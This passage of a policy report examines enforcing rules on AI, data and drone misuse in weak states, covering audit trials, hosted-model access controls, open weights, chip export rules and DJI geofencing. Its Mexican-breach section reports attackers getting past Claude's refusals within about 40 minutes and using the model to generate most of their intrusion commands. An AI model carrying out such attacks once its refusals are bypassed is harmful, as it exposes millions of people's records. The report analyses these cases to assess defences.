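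This dependence on later steps limits how far the experiment's results apply elsewhere. In the year before it began, the board had already disconnected the utilities of about 10 percent of the plants, so truthful reports went to an office that sometimes acted on them. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the board approved the interventions and sat on the study team, which a hostile regulator would not have done. Duflo and colleagues also can't separate the effects of the lottery, the central fund and the repeat measurements, and they warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate a cost of around $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300.

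More inspections on their own did much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a parallel trial that doubled the rate of inspection at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The board's officials had been good at choosing which plants to visit. They visited half the plants less than once a year and those they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times, and their chosen visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. Their information was still poor, and better monitoring would have cut emissions further.

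Lotteries are a good way for a data protection authority to assign auditors to firms, because they make cosy relationships less likely, but they are a poor way to choose which firms to inspect. Suppose that 5 percent of 10,000 businesses are serious offenders. If the authority made its 240 annual visits at random, it would find about 12 of them. If it instead visited firms that had drawn several complaints, and a quarter of those were serious offenders, it would find 60. In a corrupt agency, though, inspectors who can choose whom to visit can also take bribes to stay away.

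### Enlisting enforcers outside the state

Auditors are one kind of private enforcer, and Braithwaite (2005) argues in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* that poor states should enlist many more. He had helped to develop responsive regulation, in which regulators begin with persuasion and move to penalties only when persuasion fails, ending with the loss of a licence. This costs regulators little money because most firms settle early. He also cites a study of business students in which personal moral codes predicted intentions to break the law better than the threat of sanctions did. But firms settle early because they fear losing their licence, and a weak state may be unable to revoke it.

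When a firm ignores the regulator, Braithwaite's remedy is for the regulator to bring in allies, starting with a professional body or an advocacy group, then a foreign regulator, then an international organisation. A health ministry that can't police a multinational's drug trial can ask the US Food and Drug Administration to audit it. Advocacy groups can also recruit allies when the state is the problem. Braithwaite and a colleague had concluded from interviews that the large global accounting firms did more to regulate accounting in developing economies than the governments did. In the AI trade, allies include the supplier, the payment company and the app store, whose record with automated lenders is covered in a later section.

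Braithwaite also proposes paying people to bring cases. Medieval England, whose government had little capacity to prosecute, let informers sue offenders and keep part of the penalty. The United States revived this practice in 1986 for fraud against the federal government and had recovered over $12 billion by 2003. A whistle-blower receives 15 to 25 percent of the money if the Justice Department takes over the case, and 30 percent if it declines and the whistle-blower wins alone.

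The four chances make it fairly clear what a bounty can do. Suppose an employee of the security firm with the illegal face database can claim 25 percent of the 5,000,000 fine. If only the authority can open a case, the chance that his report leads to payment is 0.2 (a case) × 0.5 (a decision) × 0.5 (collection), or 0.05. His expected reward is then 62,500, which is little compensation for a lost career. If he may sue in his own name, the chance of a case rises to nearly 1 and his expected reward to about 312,500, before legal costs. The chances of a decision and of collection don't change, since courts and bailiffs still have to act.

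America's success with bounty hunters is doubtful evidence that they would work in weak states. American whistle-blowers come forward partly because they trust the courts to award the money and the government to pay it, which is what a weak state lacks. Braithwaite finds the American record encouraging because a strong state gained from bounty hunters even though it should need them least. He concedes that corrupt or inefficient courts may be unable to cope with a surge of private suits, but suggests that many claims would settle out of court. However, a firm has little reason to settle if it doesn't fear the judge.

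He also acknowledges that poor countries have fewer advocacy groups, with less money, and that businesses allied to a ruling family can build networks too. His paper argues from examples and includes no trial of the whole approach in a poor country. Its strongest point for private deployers is that foreign allies can replace steps that the local state performs badly. A foreign supplier doesn't need to wait for a local judgment before ending a service.

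### Laws copied without the means to enforce them

Governments often begin with the text of the law. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes how countries can undergo decades of reform and gain very little ability to administer anything. One cause is "isomorphic mimicry", in which governments adopt the outward forms of institutions that work elsewhere, and the forms hide the lack of function. Another is "premature load bearing", in which reformers place unrealistic demands on young institutions and so undermine local learning and political support. The same researchers' later book, *Building State Capability*, describes, for example, governments that introduce computer systems nobody uses and write plans nobody carries out.

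*How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compares World Bank data on the legally required time and cost of permits with what firms report in the Bank's surveys. In India in 2014, the legal steps for a construction permit would have taken about 180 days. Firms that obtained one reported 33 days on average, but some needed a single day and others a full year. The time seems to have depended on the deal each firm could strike with officials. A commentary from Effective States, a research programme on the politics of development, uses the same kind of data to argue that laws too far ahead of an agency's capability cause the agency to break down.

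Other comparisons across countries suggest that where state capability is very low, stricter rules go with less compliance. These correlations can't prove that strictness is the cause, but the deterrence condition shows how it could be. Suppose the expected fine is 75,000 and a basic rule, such as putting up a sign about the cameras, costs 50,000 to follow, so firms comply. The government then copies a foreign law that also requires impact assessments and a data protection officer, which raises the total cost of compliance to 200,000. If the fine is the same however many requirements a firm breaks, firms that would have put up the sign no longer have a reason to. As more firms stop complying, the authority's few cases cover a smaller share of offenders, so p falls too.

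This is a serious warning to governments that borrow foreign laws on data protection or AI. A borrowed law can still be useful, though, because an advocacy group can sue under it, an app store can require proof of the licence it creates, and a lender can write it into a loan agreement. A government with few inspectors would probably do better to pass a short list of duties that outsiders can check, such as a public register of face recognition systems, than a long list that only a specialist can audit.

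### From factories to software

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply in other sectors, though they believe the conflict of interest exists wherever the audited party hires the auditor. The same conflict almost certainly exists in AI. A lender that pays a consultant to certify its credit software can choose a lenient one, just as a dye works could choose a lenient auditor.

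Measurement carries over less well to software. The colleges in Gujarat could check an auditor because college and auditor measured the particles in smoke from the same chimney against the same limit, 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Software has few agreed limits of that kind. A firm can also delete a watchlist before the auditor arrives and restore it an hour later, much as a factory can turn on its filters just for the visit. But a factory can't hide its chimney, while a firm can run the forbidden search on another computer.

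Auditors could still design some tests that a second team can repeat. For example, an auditor could enrol twenty volunteers in a shop's face recognition system, have them demand that the shop delete their data, and send them back a month later to see whether the guard gets an alert. A second team repeating the test with different volunteers would expose an auditor who had invented the results. Such tests suit permanent features of a system, such as its error rate and how long it keeps data. They would rarely catch a single improper act, such as a guard looking up his former wife.

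Audits also suit factories better than users of face recognition, in both cost and coverage. The Gujarat board had a list of plants, yet in each year of the experiment about 30 percent of those that appeared to owe an audit filed none. Hardly any government has a list of firms that use face recognition. At the Gujarat price of $900, an audit would cost two and a half times what the small shop in the earlier example spends on face searches in a year, and auditing 10,000 businesses would cost $9 million a year. So audits make sense for city camera networks, banks, large lenders and the companies that sell them identity checks, all of which have a permit or contracts to lose. For small shops, complaints and pressure on the supplier are cheaper. Militias and lone criminals won't admit an auditor.

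## Access controls on AI models

The supplier of a hosted model receives every request, so it doesn't need to send an auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their access rules and regular reports on the misuse they find.

### Opening an account

Anthropic and OpenAI each sell only in countries on a published list. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* lists about 175 countries and territories, including Mexico, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Haiti. It omits China, Russia, Sudan, Somalia, Ethiopia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Libya, Mali, Myanmar and Yemen. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) attributes the exclusions to legal, regulatory and security risks. Anthropic's list does not follow state capacity closely, since it includes Haiti but not Ethiopia, which has a much stronger government. OpenAI's list is different and includes Afghanistan,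 for example. OpenAI warns that it may block accounts used anywhere it does not support.

A supplier needs some evidence of a customer's location to apply a list. New Claude users must give a phone number from a supported country and enter a code sent by text message, according to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*. OpenAI blocks customers whose payment method comes from an unsupported country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. These checks stop casual users better than determined ones, because a relative or dealer abroad can supply both the number and the card.

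Anthropic acknowledged in September 2025 that firms from excluded countries were still using Claude through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. It responded by barring any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. A Nairobi lender that is 60 percent owned by a company headquartered in China is therefore barred, although Kenya is a supported country. Enforcing this rule requires reliable ownership records, and the countries where private deployers are hardest to police often lack them.

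Identity checks are stricter, but Anthropic uses them only in some cases, such as when a customer wants certain capabilities or when a routine review selects the account. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual must show a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and business registration number. A ban is harder to evade after such a check, since returning takes another genuine document and a face to match it.

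None of this helps when an attacker uses an honest customer's account. Businesses connect their software to a model with an API key, a long password that charges the use to their account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals company data and demands money not to publish it. They stole AI keys from their victims and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Traffic on a stolen key appears to the supplier to come from a customer it has already approved.

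### Refusals, monitoring and bans

After a customer gains access, developers can block requests. They train the model to decline dangerous ones and run classifiers, smaller programs that score each request or answer for signs of misuse and can block it. Anthropic has added probes, which check the model's internal activity for the same signs.

A classifier that looks for rare attacks can raise mostly false alarms, as can a face recognition system searching a crowd. Suppose a supplier handles 10 million requests a day, 100 of which belong to real attacks. A classifier that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags one legitimate request in a thousand would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. A supplier that closed an account after a single alarm would ban mostly innocent people. It therefore has to look for patterns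 over time, and some cases need human investigators.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators work. They get leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, partners who share intelligence, and public online material. They then review what the user was doing, identify who is behind the account if the evidence allows, and ban the account. They use what they learn to improve detection.

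Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 bans. In the second half of the year it banned 1.45 million accounts, or nearly 8,000 a day, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. These totals cover every kind of violation, and fake sign-ups and spam probably make up much of them. About 3 percent of appeals succeeded, which could mean that the bans were accurate or that the reviews were hasty.

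Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts it banned for such activity, chosen because their records were detailed enough to study. Anthropic had found them through automated safeguards and its investigators' work. About two-thirds of the users had asked for help preparing an attack, such as writing malicious software, and 54 had used Claude to move around inside a network they had already entered. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Some of that rise may reflect better detection or a change in which cases had good records.

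These figures cover only the people Anthropic caught. The number it missed is unknown, so nobody outside the company can calculate a user's chance of detection. Bans can also come too late. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, so a ban the following week would have protected only later victims.

The September report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, involving criminals, suspected state groups, spyware companies and others. All the hacking it describes used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, which carry extra safeguards. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards work, because those models were available for only part of the period and Anthropic restricted who could use some of them.

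### Stronger models for approved users

AI models' refusals hinder honest security staff, because testing a network for weaknesses takes the same skills, and often the same code, as breaking into it. Suppliers therefore loosen the refusals for people they have vetted.

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals apply through ChatGPT and companies through OpenAI's sales staff, according to TestingCatalog. OpenAI says it blocks fewer requests from approved defenders looking for flaws in their own systems, but still restricts requests that could cause real-world harm. It recommends GPT-5.5 with trusted access for most defenders, who can use it to confirm that a flaw is real, study malicious software or test a repair. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate model for people authorised to attack a system to test it, requires stronger verification and closer control of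 the account.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a much shorter list of about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for general release. It gave them access through Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders a head start. By June it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

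A short list of approved organisations is easier to police than a million subscribers. Each organisation has a name, a contract and a reputation to lose, like the licensed firms on which fines and permits work best. The supplier also has few enough accounts that investigators can look into odd behaviour case by case. Restricting access this way does little to stop misuse by a dishonest employee or through a stolen password at an approved organisation.

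In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it could not check nationality in real time. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, about three weeks later, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Some American organisations had regained Mythos 5 earlier, with separate government approval.

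A supplier can therefore cut off all its customers worldwide within hours, but no local regulator could do the same to users of a downloaded program. However, Anthropic knew too little about its customers at the time to cut off only those the order named.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies, beginning with the federal tax authority. Mexico is on both companies' lists, and both had refusals, monitoring and bans in place.

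Nearly everything known about the attack comes from Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up that had a commercial reason to make it sound alarming. Gambit sells protection against such attacks, and it announced the breach in February on the same day as $61 million in funding, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). It published a technical report in April. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that attackers had entered its systems.

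Other evidence supports parts of Gambit's account. Anthropic and OpenAI both banned accounts belonging to the hacker, so the use of their models is not in doubt. *AI in the Breach*, by the security company Dragos, analyzes more than 350 files from the intrusion at the water utility serving Monterrey, most of them attack scripts written by AI. Dragos worked at Gambit's request, so its analysis checks Gambit's interpretation of the files more than their origin. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes two campaigns, discovered by Trend Micro itself, in which AI agents attacked governments and financial firms in Latin America. Nobody has shown that either campaign was the operation Gambit described.

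Accounts differ on the number of victims. In February, Gambit counted ten government bodies and a financial institution, according to *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026). By April the figure was nine agencies, both in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* and in Check Point's summary of the case. Thomson Reuters listed the tax authority and at least eight other institutions as victims, which is consistent with either count.

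Paubox's *Claude code exploited in Mexican government cyberattack*, which follows the February count, lists nine bodies: the tax authority, Mexico City's civil registry and health department, the electoral institute, four city governments and a water utility. Gambit may have dropped a tenth body for lack of proof, or merged two offices of the same government. Nine is the better figure, since it came with the fuller technical analysis, and the bank or other financial institution was never a government agency. The accounts also disagree on whether one person or a small group carried out the attack.

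The attackers copied about 150 gigabytes. According to Live Science, the data included 195 million identities and tax records, 15.5 million vehicle registrations and 3.6 million records of property owners. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* adds 220 million civil records from Mexico City, covering events such as births and marriages, and sensitive data in Jalisco on health and victims of domestic violence. Live Science gives the number of civil records as 295, probably a misprint for 295 million, which would still differ from SC Media's figure. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the largest totals can't be counts of living individuals. They presumably include companies, dead people and duplicates.

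Gambit found that Claude generated and ran about 75 percent of the attackers' commands on government computers. More than 1,000 written requests produced more than 5,000 commands, or about five each. The attackers then passed material from 305 servers through a program that used GPT-4.1 to write 2,597 reports on the servers' contents. If each report took an hour, a human analyst would need well over a year of full-time work to write them all.

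The 75 percent figure is a share of commands, which is a poor measure of importance. A person chose to attack the tax authority, kept the operation going when the models refused, and decided what to do with the results. The agencies' defences were also weak. The attack scripts exploited 20 known flaws, and SC Media attributes the success partly to infrequent software updates and password changes. A skilled team could have done all this without AI, though more slowly. The clearest effect of AI was that one person, or a few, could do a team's work.

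Claude warned at the start that the user seemed to have malicious intent, but the attackers got around its refusals in about 40 minutes. It still declined some requests over the following weeks, at times asking for evidence that the work was authorised. The refusals hindered the operation, which lasted about seven weeks, but did not stop it.

The suppliers seem to have understood the operation only when an outsider described it to them. While looking online for traces of recent attacks, Gambit's researchers recovered material from servers that the attackers controlled, including long conversations with Claude. Anthropic then investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. OpenAI said it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules, that its tools had refused them, and that it valued Gambit's approach. This appears inconsistent with the 2,597 reports,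 unless the refusals concerned other requests. Neither company gave a date for its bans in its statement.

The earlier example of a cut-off assumed that the supplier had a 0.9 chance of seeing a breach. That may be reasonable for a lender that misuses a service month after month. For a data theft that lasts a few weeks, the relevant figure is the chance that the supplier recognises the attack before the data is gone, which it apparently failed to do here.

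The bans ended the use of those accounts, but they could not recover the data or help anyone whose tax file had been stolen. Anthropic says it feeds examples of misuse back into Claude so that later models resist it better. Gambit had not tied the attack to any known group, so police had no one to arrest and suppliers could not recognise the attacker at the next sign-up. If a replacement account, with a new phone number and payment card, had cost $100, weekly bans would have cost this attacker only about $700 over the whole campaign. An identity check on anyone doing this kind of work would have raised that cost considerably, and so would a quick exchange of information between Anthropic and OpenAI, since the attacker was using both.

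### Open weights and their licences

A hacker who loses one account can also switch to a model that needs no account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abusers may already use different AI models at different stages of an operation. In October 2026 the security company Straiker described a group it calls CyberCartel, which has apparent links to Mexico and allegedly attacked more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. El Punto Crítico's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) reports that the group allegedly combined the hosted models Claude and Grok with Moonshot's open-weight Kimi. Straiker, like Gambit, sells security products, so its claims need the same caution. If they are right, the group could replace Claude with another model after a ban by Anthropic.

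The Mexican attackers had, at best, the strongest Claude models available that winter. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, which implies that downloadable models of similar ability appeared between spring and early autumn of 2026. GLM-5.2 did not finish AISI's simulated attack, which is a reason for caution, but a criminal who wanted to repeat the Mexican operation in 2027 could probably do so on rented chips, with no supplier reading the requests.

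Developers can't recall or repair copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so they have to put any access controls in place before release, while they are still deciding whether to publish the model and what to train it to refuse.

Developers can still set conditions in a licence. Meta's licence for its Llama models bans military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an old Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said the use was unauthorised but could do little else, because the researchers already had the weights and the Chinese government was unlikely to enforce an American company's terms against its own army.

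A small private user is even less likely to be sued. A developer that found the user would gain little by suing, since it gave the model away and lost no revenue. If a moneylender in Port-au-Prince broke the terms of a Chinese company's licence, a lawsuit would cost the company far more than it could collect. In the deterrence formula, the chance of detection and the chance of a lawsuit are both close to zero.

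Many licences also forbid very little. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice, so a militia can run the model without breaking the licence. Licence conditions matter mainly to companies with lawyers and foreign clients, because these companies would have to explain a breach during an audit or a sale.

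The best open-weight models now come from China, and Western governments can't order their developers to withhold models or test them before release. The Chinese government could, and it has its own reasons to worry about armed groups and fraud. But free models win Chinese companies users and influence abroad, and restrictions would reduce both.

### The American rule on rented chips

The United States can still affect how quickly new Chinese models appear, because training them takes thousands of advanced chips and American companies design the best ones. Washington has restricted exports of these chips to China since 2022. Chinese laboratories adapted by renting chips in data centres in other countries, so no chips had to be shipped to China.

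Since 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centre operators are much easier to police than the users of a model because they own buildings full of expensive equipment and need American suppliers to keep selling to them.

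Moonshot expects that losing all remote access would at least double the time between its major releases, to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A doubling to a year implies that the gap is now about six months. If releases are evenly spaced, the average age of Moonshot's newest model would rise from three months to six. Downloadable models already trail the best publicly sold models by four to eight months, and this would add roughly three months to that lag.

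This estimate favors the rule by assuming that Moonshot loses all its remote access, finds no replacement in China's own chips, and has no rival that releases good models faster. The rule had been in force for barely two weeks by early December, so there is no record yet of how operators have responded. The rule does not affect models that people have already downloaded. The delay would matter mainly for hacking, because defenders would have three more months to fix flaws using the stronger hosted models before similar models became free.

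Suppliers' account controls can also affect the supply of Chinese models, because a laboratory can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic gave this as one reason for excluding Chinese-owned firms. The only misuse case it found on its Fable and Mythos models was illicit distillation. If account checks stop some of this copying, they may slow the improvement of open models, whose use they cannot control. The size of this effect is hard to measure because Chinese laboratories also do strong research of their own.

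### Honest users who are shut out

Country lists exclude far more honest people than dangerous ones. The eight countries named above that are missing from Anthropic's list, including Sudan and Yemen, have more than 400 million inhabitants. A clinic in Addis Ababa can't buy Claude, while a gang member in Port-au-Prince with a working phone can apply for an account. Someone in an excluded country who wants to do harm can still download an open model, so the ban most affects people who obey the rules and small businesses without a technician.

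Identity checks can exclude honest users in poor countries. Anthropic's check rejects photocopies, digital identity cards and temporary paper documents, and it asks organisations for a registration number. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official identification, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. Many small firms in poor countries never register. An honest freelance security tester in Lagos with an expired passport may fail the check.

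The approved lists for the strongest models are even narrower. The June expansion of Project Glasswing included organisations in "more than fifteen countries". Even if that means nineteen, roughly nine in ten of the places where Anthropic sells its ordinary models had no organisation in the expansion. American technology companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners. The June export order briefly excluded all foreigners, however well vetted, and the first group to regain access to Mythos 5 was American.

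The suppliers have a reasonable reply. Anthropic says it wants to give defenders the most powerful tools first, and a head start lasts only while attackers lack the same tools. Starting with large software companies is sensible because their products run almost everywhere. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a ministry in Nairobi gets the fix with its next update. OpenAI says it has built its cyber defence programme on "democratized access", and it lets individuals apply. It chose to reach more defenders than Anthropic did, so it relies more heavily on verification.

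Repairs made in Seattle help only those who install them, and the attackers in Mexico exploited flaws that were already known. Admitting the agencies they attacked to Project Glasswing would not by itself have helped much, since a tool that finds more flaws is of little use to an office that hasn't fixed the old ones. Staff with time to install updates would have helped more. This weakens the claim that poor countries are exposed because they are excluded from the strongest models. It does not justify excluding competent defenders in those countries, some of whom protect banks and phone networks that millions of people use, often on local software that no large American company will examine.

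Suppliers could widen the lists without lowering the standard of proof. Many countries have a national computer emergency response team, a small public office that handles cyberattacks, which could vouch for local banks and independent testers that a supplier in California has no way to assess. But applicants in a corrupt state would have reason to bribe the team for a place on the list, and some response teams answer to security services that spy on dissidents. A supplier could limit these risks by giving each team a small quota, watching those accounts closely and dropping any team whose nominees misuse the model.

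## Controls built in by the maker: drones and satellite terminals

Unlike the supplier of a hosted AI model, a drone maker hands over the product when it sells it. After that, it can keep control only through the drone's software, the signals the drone transmits, or its choice of where to sell more drones. DJI has tried all three, including twice in countries at war.

### What a maker can build into a drone

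Geofencing is software that stops a drone from flying in set areas. According to Fortune (2015), DJI's version compares the drone's satellite position with a map of no-fly zones. The phone app warns the pilot near a zone, and the drone will not enter it. Schneier (2015) reports in *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones* that an update that year added a list of coordinates around Washington. The drone's motors would not start inside a 15-mile zone.

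Because the drone makes this check itself, the block works without a connection to DJI. But this also means the owner holds the device, the software and the list of zones, and can tamper with any of them. Schneier, a security researcher, compared geofencing to the copy protection on films and music and predicted that it would fail in the same ways.

DJI let owners with verified accounts temporarily unlock some zones. It verified them by credit card or mobile phone number, and said its verification partners might give those details to investigators after an accident or a crime. The details help police who can trace a card or phone number to a person, but are much less useful where street traders sell SIM cards registered to strangers.

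Identification signals leave the pilot free to fly but reveal the flight to others. American rules require most drones to use Remote ID, which broadcasts the equivalent of a licence plate. DJI also sold a receiver called AeroScope that showed the position of a nearby DJI drone and its pilot. In March 2022 Ukraine's deputy prime minister accused Russian forces of using AeroScope to find Ukrainian drone pilots and strike them. DJI called the charge "complete nonsense". Whether or not the charge was true, such a signal is as useful to a militia with a receiver as to an army. To stop an attack, someone also has to act on the signal quickly. In West Africa, most armed drones reach their target within two to seven minutes of launch.

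A maker learns less from activation than one might expect, because a dealer can activate the drone before passing it on. A maker can also stop selling in a country altogether.

### Iraq, Syria and Ukraine

By April 2017 DJI had drawn no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State fighters were attaching bombs to commercial drones. DJI made no announcement, and a drone analyst spotted the zones first, according to Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017). DJI did not tell VICE News whether anyone had asked for the zones. Its spokeswoman said geofencing was there to advise pilots and "was never intended to enforce laws".

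Gizmodo doubted that the zones would do much, because they covered only DJI's products, simple hacking could defeat them, and Islamic State also flew other brands and homemade aircraft. The National reported that manufacturers were wary of an arms race over software that users could readily hack, and cited estimates that DJI held as much as 85 percent of the world market. Even at that share, the other 15 percent would easily supply a group that needed a few dozen aircraft.

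There seems to be no public count of the flights the zones stopped. Islamic State lost Mosul, its largest city, that July and Raqqa in October, so any later fall in its drone attacks could have come from losing workshops and launch sites. The zones probably stopped the less skilled pilots for a while, which may have helped during a battle, but how much is unknown.

On 26 April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the drone maker DJI suspended business in both countries while it reassessed "compliance requirements in various jurisdictions" (DJI 2022). Its spokesman gave the broader reason that the company wanted to help ensure nobody used its drones in combat (Gordon 2022, *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia*). *DJI in Russia and Ukraine* (Magill 2022) described the halt as a response to criticism. A month earlier, Europe's largest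 electronics retailer, MediaMarkt, had taken DJI's products off its shelves.

The halt had no effect on drones already in either country. Both armies kept flying DJI aircraft in large numbers, because volunteers and traders bought the same drones from shops in other countries and carried them in. In the earlier formula, the share of value with no replacement was therefore close to zero.

Before the halt, DJI had offered to take the stronger measure of geofencing all of Ukraine, which would have grounded all its drones there. This would have stopped both the Ukrainians using the drones to track Russian convoys and the Russians using them to film their own attacks, because a geofence follows a border on a map and applies to every drone inside it. The offer is also hard to reconcile with DJI's position that geofencing is only advice to pilots.

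### From blocks to warnings

DJI has since removed most of its hard blocks in Europe and the United States. It began in January 2024 with Britain and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France, and extended the change to the United States on 13 January 2025. DJI said its no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on official aviation data. The app now alerts the pilot, who decides whether to fly on.

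DJI defended the change by arguing that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and that none had made geofencing compulsory in more than ten years. It said the old system's zones did not always match official ones, and that the system delayed lawful users. Rescue services, for example, might have instant permission from the aviation authority and still have to wait for DJI to review an application by hand. DJI also said there was no evidence that the European change had increased risk, and it denied any link to American politics at a time when Congress was considering restricting its products.

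Critics replied that the blocks had prevented careless flights. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* pointed out that drones under 250 grams were losing geofencing even though their owners can also switch off Remote ID. The week before, a DJI drone of that size had damaged the wing of an aeroplane fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. The blocks were in force at the time, so the collision is weak evidence for keeping them. Commercial UAV News disputed DJI's claim that Remote ID makes enforcement much easier, because the technology has limits and owners of older drones probably often ignore the rule.

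DJI's reasons for using on-screen warnings are good where a pilot can lose a licence or be fined. They depend on an aviation authority that finds offenders, which weak states lack. A warning will not deter a militia's pilot, though by DJI's current reasoning he is responsible for the flight.

### Armed groups' drones in Africa

The best early count is in Morais Figueiredo's *The Use of Uncrewed Aerial Systems by Non-State Armed Groups*, published in 2024 by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. She collected publicly reported incidents in Africa from January 2018 to June 2023. She drew on the conflict database ACLED, UN reports, think tank studies, and news in English, French and Portuguese. For each incident she recorded the date, place, group, type of drone, purpose and target.

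Morais Figueiredo's totals by country add up to about 70 drone incidents. Groups on the UN's terrorist lists accounted for 53 percent, rebels for 12 percent and private military companies for 9 percent; the user was unknown in the remaining 26 percent. Surveillance and reconnaissance made up 43 percent of the uses and direct strikes 6 percent. She nevertheless concluded that African armed groups had not yet successfully used drones as weapons. The strikes in her data presumably include failed or unconfirmed attempts and some by private military companies.

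She offers the data as a guide to trends and warns that many flights unconnected to an attack go unreported. UN missions write regular reports, so sightings near their bases are probably overrepresented. The sources also contain very little information about where the drones came from. The most useful evidence on that came from UN experts' interviews with former fighters and abductees.

In September 2023, within three months of her last entry, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel (the dry belt south of the Sahara), JNIM, dropped explosives from a drone on a militia camp in central Mali. It was the first documented drone strike by an armed group in the region, according to Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*. They count 245 armed-group drone incidents in seven West and Central African countries between then and 3 July 2026. Defenders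 used jammers, interceptors or air-defence missiles in only ten of them.

Other counts are lower. ADF Magazine, published by the US military's Africa Command, reports nearly 60 attacks across Africa in 2025, almost three times the 2024 number. *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack is the first-ever* (Serwat, 2026) cites ACLED figures of over 100 cases of drone violence by JNIM since 2023 and 16 incidents since 2024 involving Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which fights mainly in Nigeria. *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa*, a BBC report carried by Class FM, also uses ACLED data and reports at least 69 strikes by JNIM.

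These totals measure different things. If there were about 20 attacks in 2024 and 60 in 2025, the count of 245 would leave about 165 for the last four months of 2023 and the first half of 2026, which is hard to believe. Some researchers count only strikes, while others include scouting flights or ground assaults involving a drone. All agree that use rose steeply through 2025.

### The attack on Niamey airport

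On the night of 28 January 2026, fighters from Islamic State Sahel Province rode into Niger's capital on motorcycles and attacked its international airport and the air base beside it, which houses most of the country's military aircraft. ADF Magazine puts their number at 30. Satellite images showed damage to at least three hangars. An ammunition depot caught fire, a helicopter burned and two civilian airliners were damaged.

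The drones' role in the attack is uncertain. ADF Magazine says the attackers used nearly a dozen armed drones. Serwat notes that some reports mention only mortars and rocket-propelled grenades, and Lyammouri and Milnes found sources divided over whether the drones dropped explosives or scouted and guided fire. Serwat suggests that ISWAP may have lent more experienced pilots, because an Islamic State video showed fighters speaking Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad area. Muresan (2026), in *From the Middle East to the Sahel*, considers ISWAP operators the more plausible culprits, but she relies largely on the same evidence.

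JNIM attacked the same airport on 18 June, killing 11 soldiers and two civilians, according to Associated Press (2026). It was the third attack on an airport in Niger in six months, according to ACLED's *What does the Niamey airport attack mean for Niger's security?* (2026). In January, drones accompanied gunmen who had already reached the capital. Grounding the drones might have made the attackers' fire less accurate, but the gunmen would still have reached the hangars.

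### Which drones they fly, and how much AI is in them

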